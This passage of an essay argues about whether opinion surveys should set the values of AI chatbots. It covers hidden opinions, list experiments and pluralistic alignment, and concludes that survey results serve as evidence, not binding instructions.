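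Survey respondents may also not feel free to say what they think. In Nigeria, where the law punishes same-sex relationships, 96% of respondents told Pew's interviewers face to face that homosexuality is morally unacceptable. Some of them may have hidden a different opinion. Even if two people concealed a more tolerant view for each one who expressed it, the majority would still be 88%. But the minority would be three times as large as the survey suggests, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a minority exists and how many people a rule would affect.

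Researchers can reduce the pressure to hide an opinion with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to say whether they do. The estimate is imprecise, however. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, too wide to measure a small minority. The method also can't help where censorship has shaped what people sincerely believe, because they aren't hiding their opinions.

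There is a strong democratic reply to these objections. If public opinion has no authority, officials, judges or a company's staff will decide about the wait and what chatbots tell people about it. They make moral mistakes too, and theirs are harder for others to correct. People who must live under a rule have a claim to a say in it, even when they may be wrong. Someone who dismisses the 60% as prejudiced should explain why their own judgement deserves more weight than millions of other people's.

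This reply supports giving people power over decisions, but it gives a survey much less authority than a vote. Voters know that their choice will have consequences, hear arguments beforehand, and can reverse the decision later. Courts and constitutions limit what they can do to a minority. A values survey has none of these features. Respondents answer a stranger's questions in an hour or so, and most don't know that a developer might use their answers to train a model. Pew's questions about personal morality also don't cover what the law should be.

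Combining people's preferences does not make a chatbot democratic. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that when developers fit models to average preferences, this is often called democratic, although it obscures legitimate differences between people. Some communities may not want to be represented this way at all. Ziems and colleagues report that many communities, particularly Indigenous groups, object to having their data and opinions collected for AI. The researchers argue that developers should respect a group's choice to stay out.

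A survey result is therefore better used as evidence than as an instruction. The legislator can learn from it that 40% of the country would live under a rule they reject, which is a reason to look for an exemption or a shorter wait. The developer has even less reason to treat the view of the 60% as binding, because users did not elect the company and cannot vote it out, and the chatbot can explain both views without preventing anyone from acting on theirs.
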